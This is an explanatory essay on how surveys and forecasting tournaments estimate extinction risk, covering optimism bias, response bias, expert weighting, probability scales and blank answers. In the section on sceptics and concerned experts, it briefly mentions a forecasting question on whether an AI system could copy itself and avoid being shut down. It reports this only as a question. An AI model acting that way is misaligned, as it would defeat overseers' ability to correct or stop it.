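Overestimating the average risk can also make people look optimistic. Suppose a disease affects 5% of people, but a class of students thinks it affects 20%. The students know that everyone who will get the disease has a family history of it, and so do 20% of those who won't. Those with no family history correctly put their own risk at 0%. Those with a family history, who make up 24% of the class, put theirs at about 56%. The average student's estimate of their own risk is then about 13%, well below the 20% they all give for the average person. They have all reasoned correctly from the same wrong figure, without flattering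 themselves. People often overestimate rare dangers, as the students in Oregon did with deaths from botulism.

In *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), Harris, de Molière and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for these statistical effects and found no remaining optimism. Defenders of the earlier research reply that the criticism applies mainly to studies that compare a group's average with zero, and much less to studies that compare each person's estimate with a separate measure of that person's risk.

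*Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)*, by Justin Kruger and Jeremy Burrus, also makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation. Kruger and Burrus found that people thought themselves less likely than average to experience rare events and more likely than average to experience common ones. People therefore looked optimistic about rare misfortunes but pessimistic about common misfortunes and rare pieces of luck. Wishful thinking should make them optimistic about all three. Kruger and Burrus think people concentrate on their own chances and forget that a rare event is unlikely to happen to the average person too.

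### Risks that everyone shares

These findings have very little bearing on extinction. If humanity dies out, everyone dies, so nobody can think they are less likely than their neighbour to die in that event. Weinstein's measure of optimism would be zero for every respondent, however hopeful they were.

After a tornado hit Iowa City in 2006, researchers questioned students, randomly chosen residents and people whose neighbourhoods it had damaged. According to Nautilus' *Why Everyone Thinks They're Safer Than Average*, all three groups thought they were less likely than the average person to be affected in future, both soon afterwards and a year later. People can still compare their risk with others' when a disaster strikes a whole town, because a tornado destroys some houses and misses others, and they can hope that the next one will miss theirs. Tornadoes are also rare, so the statistical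 effects that Harris and Hahn described could account for some of the result.

Three of the four forms (wishful thinking, temperament and good evidence) could still affect an estimate of extinction. For example, a respondent might put extinction at 1% when the evidence points to 5% because they find it so unpleasant to contemplate. The studies of personal risk can't show that this happens, and they give no reason to think that the 19% from Oxford was too low.

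### How a survey can overstate worry without any biased answers

A survey can produce a high median even if nobody who answers it is biased. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 infectious disease specialists put the chance of extinction by an engineered pandemic at 20%, and the other 900 put it at 1%. The median is 1%. If half of the worried specialists return a questionnaire but only 5% of the others do, the organisers receive 50 answers of 20% and 45 answers of 1%, so they report a median of 20%.

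Survey researchers call this problem *unit non-response*, meaning that people receive the questionnaire and never answer it. Selection can also begin much earlier. A student who thinks a disease could end humanity has a reason to make a career of studying it, and a researcher who holds that view has a reason to travel to a conference on catastrophes. The Oxford respondents had all chosen to attend such a conference before anyone gave them the survey. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* used the survey's 2% estimate for engineered pandemics to calculate the value of preventing them, and listed the survey's lack of any allowance for response bias as a weakness.

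Self-selected groups can give very different estimates. The Harvard audience's average before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 18.3% among the AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey. The extra assumption in the Harvard question may explain part of the gap, but the audience was also not a random sample, because its members had chosen to hear the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

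*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a related pattern among AI experts: those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Many of the experts surveyed had little exposure to the field's main ideas. The survey's author calls this a gap in "safety literacy" and thinks it influences how people assess the risk. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and those who find the first few arguments unconvincing are likely to stop reading. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years, or assign some of them at random to study the arguments.

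### What the response checks can rule out

AI Impacts has tried to limit selection by saying little about its surveys in the invitations. For the first, in 2016, the researchers left the content and goals out of the email and kept the questionnaire to 12 minutes. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 21% of the people they invited responded. The researchers compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin.

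The organisers of a later survey of AI researchers, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at two leading conferences in 2018. Respondents were more likely to work at universities and had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. The organisers did not consider these differences worrying.

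*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 15% of those invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey took part. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate is about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, as this one was, so 15% was not unusually low. The researchers looked for signs of response bias, both in who took part and in who answered particular questions, and found none that would change the results much.

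These checks show that the respondents did not differ much from other researchers in age, fame or nationality, but they provide little evidence about differences in worry. Two professors of the same age at the same university, with equally good publication records, can disagree completely about extinction, and only one of them may open the email. A vague invitation reduces this bias at the start, but people can still abandon the questionnaire once they see its topic. With a response rate of 15%, the true median could in principle be anywhere, depending on the views of the other 85%.

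Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom describe a more direct check in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They had asked several groups of experts when AI would match humans at most jobs, and suspected that people who thought this unlikely, or the idea confused, had refused to answer. One conference speaker had certainly refused for that reason, replying, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and personally pressed them to reply. Of the three who did, two expected such AI earlier than the average for their group, and the third gave a date between the group's median and its mean.

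This was the right kind of check because it compared the answers themselves, but three people are too few to support a conclusion. The 25 who refused twice may also have been the most hostile.

In a stronger version, researchers would randomly assign people different payments for answering, perhaps nothing, $50 or $500. The larger payments should attract people with little interest in the subject. If the median estimate of extinction risk fell as the response rate rose, the researchers would have measured the selection effect and could estimate how much further the median would fall if everyone answered.

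### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people worked on these questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the two numbers.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others.

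A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed about how bad a catastrophe would get as well as how likely one was. Dividing the second row by the first suggests that experts thought about 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 11% for superforecasters. (This is only a rough guide, because the medians may come from different people.)

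Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants were patiently weighing clues about the distant future, but makes more sense if they were looking for evidence to support what they already believed, which is easier when no outcome will embarrass them. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

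That pattern can also be explained without bias, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. The same people also overestimated how much long-run risk the other participants saw. This was a real error, because the organisers knew what the others had forecast, but someone can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI.

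Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a response. By then, they had forgotten their own reasoning. Others doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects, or suspected that putting people in teams of experts and superforecasters had made them stubborn.

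Selection affected the tournament as well. According to a commenter quoting the full report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use evidence to do the most good and has long treated preventing extinction as a priority. Another commenter gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If less worried experts dropped out sooner, the experts' median forecast would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing the first forecasts of experts who left and those who stayed would show whether this happened.

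Participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. This could reflect a gloomy temperament, a considered belief that governments handle every kind of crisis badly, or a habit of writing 5% where another person writes 0.5%. Questions about welcome events could help to tell these explanations apart, because a gloomy person should rate such events unlikely, while a person who habitually writes large numbers should rate them likely.

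### Sceptics and the concerned

Scott Alexander suspected in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten) that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too short when they had a dozen other questions to answer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project on AI alone, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

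One project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. The concerned experts came through recommendations from the project's funder and the effective altruism movement. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking to the other side, including on video calls, and the median concerned expert spent 31.

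The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both sides which questions about events before 2030 would change their minds once answered. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

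The two groups agreed far more about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would eventually do humanity severe harm, such as halving the population or making most people miserable, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would take over from humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

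Optimism is an awkward name for the sceptics' view. Several of them called a 1% risk far too high, and as a group they thought severe harm from AI was quite likely in the long run. Their low figure for 2100 came largely from a belief that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Neither starting point is obviously a bias, though each can become one if people apply it without looking at the details of the case.

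The 22 participants can't show how common either view is, because the organisers picked people who disagreed. They would have found a wide gap even if nearly every other expert had answered 2%.

### Forecasts that have resolved

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of its 172 questions. Participants had clearly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

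| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because the same advances in language models produced all of them.

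Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster thought machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert thought 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

These results are hard to explain by saying that experts are pessimists and superforecasters are optimists, because experts were more hopeful about clean energy. Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Extinction would be an enormous change, so if the same tendency affects forecasts of it, that could explain the experts' higher estimates without any pessimism.

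The surprises about AI don't show that participants underestimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. That chance is the probability that powerful AI arrives multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe *if* it arrives. In the follow-up project, the median sceptic already put the arrival of AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures gives a rough idea of the second probability:

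0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13% for the sceptics

20% / 0.88 ≈ 23% for the concerned

Even if the sceptics became certain that such AI would arrive, their estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%, so nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens afterwards. Faster progress could still matter, since it leaves less time to make AI safe and more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. Nobody can work out the size of those effects from a mathematics score.

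### Weighting experts by known answers

If some experts judge better than others, an organiser could give the better judges' answers more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, devised a well-known way to do this. Experts first answer a set of test questions about quantities that the organiser knows and they don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three figures, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible values into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values will fall in these bands about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

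The organiser compares those shares, *p*, with the shares *s* in which the true values really fell. With *N* questions, the measure of disagreement is

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where Σ means adding up the results for the four bands. The *calibration score* is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a disagreement at least this large by bad luck. Here are two invented experts who answered ten questions:

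| | Lowest band | Second band | Third band | Highest band | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | n/a |
| Gita | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hugo | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Hugo was overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained nine. Cooke also scores how narrow an expert's ranges are, because anyone can capture the true values by giving enormous ranges. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the narrowness score, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Gita would get more than 400 times Hugo's weight if their ranges were equally narrow.

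The method gives less weight to overconfident experts, such as the engineers who predicted the height of the embankment, but it can also increase random error. If two out of ten experts get almost all the weight, the result has about as much random error as a survey of two people, more than twice as much as an equally weighted average of all ten.

A good forecasting record on one set of short-term questions can carry over to another. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes forecasting contests that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015, with hundreds of questions about world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, found several ways to make volunteers' forecasts more accurate. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* mentions a group of practised amateurs who seem to have beaten infectious disease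 specialists on several forecasts about Covid-19.

In the tournament, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate in the short run. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. So giving more weight to the accurate participants would probably have left the median estimate for extinction about the same.

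Skill may still make a difference despite the lack of a correlation. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so they did little to separate good forecasters from lucky ones, and luck hides any real connection. With 169 people, a correlation must be above roughly 0.15 to be statistically significant.

The choice of test questions could also decide the result. Questions about AI would have favoured the experts, who gave higher estimates of extinction risk, while questions about climate technology would have favoured the superforecasters, who gave lower ones. An organiser who knew this could pick the questions that led to the answer they wanted.

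A rule that always predicted no change was more accurate than the typical participant, but it can't help estimate extinction risk because it would always put the chance at zero. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts worked better than looking for the best forecasters. The median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely participants' scores varied), while the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

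### Predicting other people's forecasts

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and nobody knows which short-term events are good signs of long-term ones. Participants in the 2022 tournament therefore also predicted what others would forecast, and the organisers could score these predictions at once by comparing them with the actual forecasts. The Institute calls success at this *intersubjective accuracy*.

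The reasoning is that if the other forecasters are well informed and try hard to be right, the best way to predict their answer is often to work out the right answer. Participants then have a reason to think carefully about a question that will not resolve in their lifetimes.

Participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. This might mean that better judges see less danger, but it could also happen if people assume that others agree with them. Suppose six people put extinction at 1% and three put it at 20%, and each predicts that the group's median will match their own answer. The median is 1%, so the six predict it exactly and the three are far off. The low estimates go with accurate predictions only because more people hold them, and the result would be the same if the true risk were 20%.

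Paying participants to predict other people's answers also rewards them for knowing which views are fashionable. Participants should therefore give their own estimate separately from their prediction, so that nobody loses money by disagreeing with the majority. Organisers could then look at people who hold an unusual view but still predict the majority's view accurately. These people at least know which opinion they are rejecting, though their reasons may be bad.

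## How the answer scale changes very small probabilities

Someone who thinks human extinction is very unlikely can give a different probability depending on whether the survey asks for a percentage, asks for odds, or lists answers to choose from.

### The bottom of the percentage scale

On a percentage scale, 1% feels like the lowest value. People mostly see percentages in exam marks, opinion polls and shop sales, where nearly all of them lie between 1 and 99. A respondent who believes that extinction has a one-in-a-million chance, but writes 1% because nothing smaller comes to mind, overstates that probability by a factor of ten thousand.

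*Anchoring* is one of two habits that contribute to such errors. It is the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen or thought of, even if that number has little to do with the question. In the study of causes of death, for example, people who started from a higher figure mostly gave higher estimates. A question that asks for a percentage can have this effect without showing a number, because the percent sign brings a range to mind.

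Experts also tend to round to familiar numbers. Rounding 4% to 5% does little harm, but there are few familiar percentages below 1%, so someone who thinks the chance is about 0.02% may write 1% or 0.

Avital Morris, who wrote up the Forecasting Research Institute's research plans after its 2022 tournament, describes two opposite errors with tiny probabilities. People usually treat them as zero, but give an unlikely event too much weight when asked to think about it. Barron and Yechiam found both errors in one experiment in 2009. People overestimated a rare event when they judged its probability, but made choices as if it were less likely than it was. Respondents to an extinction survey are judging probabilities, so they seem more likely to overestimate them.

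In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, gave an example of how people use percentages. A New York Times journalist had asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger recalled it, she said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, and then gave about 15%. That is three times the Oxford median for AI.

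### One question in two formats

The Institute also asked the tournament's extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their median answers in percentages fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

The Institute then gave the same people a different form. It listed ten events with their probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents estimated the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

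| Median answer, by 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government that compared costs and benefits would make an enormous effort to remove the first risk and very little to remove the second.

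The respondents were more consistent about how the two risks compare. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. People may judge which danger is larger more consistently than they judge how large either one is.

The lower figures may not be more accurate, even though they came from the more careful-looking question. A probability of 1 in 15 million would make extinction by 2100 less likely than a random newborn becoming president. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago. If such impacts happen once in 66 million years, the chance of one in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 1 in 850,000, nearly 18 times the respondents' estimate for all causes of extinction combined. The real risk of extinction by asteroid is lower, because some people might survive an impact and astronomers have found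 most of the large asteroids nearby without finding one on course to hit us. But the 1 in 15 million also has to cover war, disease and every other cause.

### The scale or the examples?

The Institute's second form asked for odds instead of percentages and also added examples, several of them very unlikely. Everyone had answered in percentages first, so some of the change could also come from thinking about the question a second time, though that alone is very unlikely to explain a 750,000-fold drop.

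Some evidence suggests that the examples affected people's answers. In later work, the Institute cut the least likely examples from the list. Karger said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that several people then chose the lowest number still on it. These people may have had no idea how small that number was. Or they may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything listed, in which case their answer depended on where the list ended.

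The odds format could also lower answers by itself. People often hear "one in a million" about lotteries and freak accidents, so "1 in" may make them think of rare events, just as a percent sign may make them think of ordinary ones. Writing 1 in 10 million is also easier than writing 0.00001%.

Another known effect of odds would raise answers in the second format, so it can't explain why they fell. Denes-Raj et al. found in three experiments that people judge an unlikely event less likely when they read its probability as "1 in 20" than as "10 in 200". If "1 in 20" also seems smaller than "5 in 100", people would have to write a probability higher than 1 in 20 to express the feeling they attach to 5%.

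A split-ballot experiment could separate the scale from the examples:

| | Rare examples | Everyday examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Lightning 0.0003%, president 0.00001% | Coin 50%, one face of a die 17% |
| "1 in X" | Lightning 1 in 300,000, president 1 in 10 million | Coin 1 in 2, one face of a die 1 in 6 |

If people in the left-hand column gave tiny answers in both formats, the examples would be the cause. If people in the bottom row gave tiny answers whichever examples they saw, the cause would be the odds format.

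The researchers should also report how many people changed their answers, because a median can mislead. Suppose that 51 people out of 100 say 5% and 49 say one in a million. If two of the 51 switch, the median drops from 5% to one in a million, although the other 98 answers are the same. A few extreme answers can also shift an average while the median stays the same. In experiments on the "unlikelihood effect", people judged an outcome less likely, on average, when they learned how improbable each path to it was. But Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group who gave extremely low answers. The Institute's respondents answered in both formats, so dividing each person's first answer by their second would show whether most of them changed by a similar factor.

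None of this would show which format gives more accurate answers. To test this, Karger suggested asking about rare events whose frequency has been recorded, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. By September 2024, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had begun a large experiment on this. In forecasts from the first few hundred people, some ways of asking about unlikely events produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that the result might not hold up.

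### Would experts change their answers as much?

The effect is probably smaller among the tournament's own participants. Most of the experts had thought about these risks beforehand and may have arrived with a number in mind. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and can give tiny answers even when asked for a percentage. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million.

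But their records come from questions with much larger probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million gets practically zero. A forecaster who always wrote 1% for one-in-a-million events would score almost as well as one who wrote the correct probability, and would have little chance to discover the error. Checking whether someone's one-in-a-million forecasts are well calibrated would take millions of them.

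Technical training does not seem to be enough either. In a gambling experiment published in 1948, Preston and Baratta found that people treated small chances as larger than they were and large chances as smaller. This was true of students and of university teachers of mathematics, statistics and psychology, most of them professors. The professors were weighing chances rather than estimating them, but they almost certainly understood what a probability is.

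Even if the change of format divided superforecasters' answers by 1,000 instead of 750,000, their median for extinction would still fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000.

When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Karger, the Institute had not yet tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. Morris describes plans to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves when judging tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had recommended that anyone who has to judge probabilities below 1% practice in simulated worlds and be given answer options fine enough to express such small probabilities.

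Morris also suggests asking for comparisons. A forecaster who can't say whether a risk is 0.001% or 0.000001% may still be able to say whether it is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning. Researchers could then repeat the question with rarer and rarer events until the answer changed. Forecasters wouldn't have to invent a number, but they would need a fair sense of how rare lightning strikes are. The choice of comparisons could also become a new anchor.

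According to Morris, some advocates of the precautionary principle, which favours caution when a danger is uncertain, argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.000001% from 0.001%, governments should treat the lower forecast of a catastrophe as the higher one. This makes sense if forecasters are equally likely to err in either direction and the precautions are cheap. But if forecasters mostly err upwards, because they rarely think in millionths, their forecasts already exaggerate the danger and the rule would exaggerate it further.

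### Averaging answers near zero

When answers differ by factors of ten, the summary figure depends heavily on how the analyst combines them. Suppose that four of eleven experts put a risk at 1%, three at 0.1% and four at 0.01%. The ordinary average, or mean, is

(4 × 1% + 3 × 0.1% + 4 × 0.01%) / 11 ≈ 0.39%

The median is 0.1%, since the sixth of the eleven answers is 0.1%. The *geometric mean* of *n* answers is the *n*th root of their product:

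(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The geometric mean here is also 0.1%, because four answers are ten times higher than that and four are ten times lower, so the errors cancel. They don't cancel in the ordinary mean, because each high answer is 0.9 percentage points above 0.1% and each low answer is only 0.09 points below it. The four answers of 1% make up 92% of the sum used to calculate the ordinary mean.

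Changing a single answer shows what each summary is sensitive to:

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.39% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One 1% becomes 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| One 0.01% becomes 1 in 15 million | 0.39% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Making the low answers even lower hardly changes the mean but does reduce the geometric mean, sometimes too much. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero.

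Real surveys have the same problem. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes several studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website that pays people for small tasks. Across the studies, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, and the mean from 11% to 18%. Between 11% and 18% of people put the chance at 50% or more. If 11% of a sample give an answer that high, the mean is at least 5.5%, even if everybody else answers zero. Some of these people may have been sincere, while others may have misread the question or clicked at random. When the true figure is close to zero, a careless answer can be far too high but only slightly too low.

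The mean is sometimes the right choice, though. Suppose the eleven experts disagree because each has a different theory of the danger, and one of the theories is exactly right, but nobody can tell which. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability of the disaster is 0.39%. A median of 0.1% would ignore the four-in-eleven chance that the risk is 1%. The geometric mean is better when everyone is estimating the same quantity from similar evidence and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Disagreement about extinction probably comes from both differing theories and errors in estimation, so an organiser should publish all the individual answers and let readers combine them in more than one way.

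### Lists of ready-made answers

Surveys can remedy the missing small numbers by listing them as answer options. An online survey about existential catastrophe from AI offered 33 options: 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, every whole percentage from 1% to 10%, and multiples of five from 15% to 100%. Respondents who thought the risk was tiny could say so without counting zeros.

But such a list can create an anchor of its own. Fourteen of the 33 answers were below 10% and only two were above 90%, and the low ones came first. A respondent could reasonably conclude that low answers were normal and that the list's author expected them. Someone who looked for the middle of the list would instead get a hint to answer higher, because the seventeenth answer was 20%.

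A list could instead use equal steps on a logarithmic scale, where each step divides the probability by ten. *The Improbability Scale* proposes the measure

*IS* = −log₁₀(*p*)

where *p* is the probability. A certain event has the value 0, rolling a seven with two dice 0.8, being dealt a royal flush in poker 5.8, and winning the Powerball lottery 8.1. On this scale, the public's two median answers about extinction are 1.3 and 7.2. The numbers are easy to write down, and the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million is as plain as the difference between 3 and 6.

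A logarithmic scale from 0 to 10 also has a middle, at 5, which stands for 1 in 100,000. A respondent who believes that a risk is 1% might drift a quarter of the way from that answer towards the middle of the scale. On the logarithmic scale, she would move from 2 to 2.75 and report about 0.18%. On the list of 33 answers, she would move from the sixth answer to about the ninth and report 4%. The second report is about 22 times the first, although she holds the same belief and drifts the same fraction of the way to the middle.

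Every scale has anchors, so the safest design is probably to randomly assign respondents to different scales and publish each set of results separately. An organiser could also let people choose a broad band first, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then a figure within it. The organiser could then restate each answer in the other format, such as "1 in 20" for 5%, and ask whether it still seems right.

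### The small numbers from Oxford

At least some of the 2008 respondents gave answers below 1%. The median estimates of extinction risk were 0.03% for nuclear terrorism and 0.05% for natural pandemics, so at least half of those who answered each question gave a figure that low or lower. If the form offered ready-made answers, those must have included some very small probabilities.

Like the 19%, these figures may not be anyone's actual answer. The 0.03% could be halfway between two middle answers of 0.01% and 0.05%, and the 0.5% for nanotech accidents could be halfway between 0 and 1%. The two middle answers can easily be far apart because there are so few familiar numbers below 1%.

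Of the table's 24 medians for separate causes, 15 are multiples of 5% and another three are exactly 1%. Some respondents behind the 5% medians for AI and nanotech weapons could therefore have believed 3% or 7% and rounded. That would matter little. It would be more serious if some wrote 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", and would have written 1 in 10,000 on a form that asked for odds.

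The low medians for terrorism and natural pandemics seem to count against that, but the low and high figures could come from different people. A person who writes 0.03% in one row and 5% in another is evidently comfortable with small numbers and thinks the second danger more than 150 times as likely. The medians could be the same, though, if half of the respondents wrote tiny figures in every row and the other half never went below 1%.

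Sandberg and Bostrom's plots of individual answers can show how far apart the answers were and roughly whether they bunched at 1%, 5% and 10%. A cluster at 5% would look the same whether people had reasoned their way to that figure or had picked a number that sounded small, so the plots can't explain any bunching. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 100%, answers of 0.03% and 0.0001% would both sit on the bottom line, though one is 300 times the other. The best evidence would be each person's answers side by side, which would show whether the people who gave 5% for AI also gave figures below 1% on other questions. The plots use identical grey dots, so readers can't tell which answers came from the same person.

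## Blank answers and answers of zero

The Oxford medians exclude blank answers, though Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that some of them might have meant zero. If many did, the median for a disaster left out the people most certain that it would not happen, and was therefore too high.

Survey researchers call this *item non-response*: somebody returns the form but leaves a question blank. (People who never return the form cause a similar problem on a larger scale.)

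### What a blank can mean

People leave boxes empty for different reasons, and some of those reasons would show in the rest of the form.

| What the respondent meant | How the Oxford form might look |
|---|---|
| Zero | Figures for a million and a billion deaths, but nothing under extinction |
| No opinion | Both nanotechnology causes blank, everything else filled in |
| "Nobody can put a number on this" | No figures at all, but a long list of advice for policymakers |
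| Fatigue | Answers stop partway through and never resume |
| A misunderstanding | Nuclear war blank, because the respondent thought the row for all wars covered it |

These patterns are only hints, because a person who leaves just the extinction column empty may think extinction is impossible or may have no idea what to write. People sometimes refuse to answer survey questions about money because they think the interviewer wants a precise figure, according to Vazquez Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest (2003), in *Nonparametric Bounds in the Presence of Item Nonresponse, Unfolding Brackets, and Anchoring*. The same worry could easily stop someone who thinks a risk is "small" but can't choose between 0.1% and 0.001%.

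Respondents probably used blanks to mean zero more often for some risks than for others. Someone could easily believe that nuclear terrorists could not kill everyone on Earth. But to give zero for extinction from any cause, a respondent has to rule out every cause, including unknown ones, so a blank there more likely came from someone who found the question too hard or had given up. If so, leaving out the blanks distorted the 0.03% figure for nuclear terrorism more than the 19% figure for extinction from any cause.

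### When an analyst can ignore blanks

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when it is safe to ignore the reasons for missing answers. For example, an invented survey asks 50 AI researchers and 50 biologists for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. All the AI researchers answer, and 80% of them say 1% or more. Only 25 biologists answer, and 20% of those say 1% or more. So 45 of the 75 people who answered, or 60%, put the risk at 1% or more.

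*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* defines answers as *missing completely at random* if every person is equally likely to leave a blank. This would happen if a printer dropped the question from a few random forms, and the analyst would lose only sample size. Here, all the blanks came from biologists, so the answers are very unlikely to be missing completely at random.

The biologists may have skipped the question because AI is outside their field, whatever number they would have given. Statisticians call such answers *missing at random*. The name is confusing, because it allows the chance of a blank to depend on things the analyst knows, such as a person's field, as long as it doesn't also depend on the missing answer:

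*P*(blank | *y*, *v*) = *P*(blank | *v*)

Here *y* is the answer the person would have given, and *v* is what the analyst knows about them. The 25 biologists who didn't answer would then have answered much like the 25 who did, so the share of all 100 people who put the risk at 1% or more is 50%, the average of 80% and 20%.

But perhaps the biologists who left the question blank thought the risk was zero and saw no point in writing it down. The chance of a blank would then depend on the missing answer, making the answers *missing not at random*. None of the 25 would have said 1% or more, so the share would be 45%.

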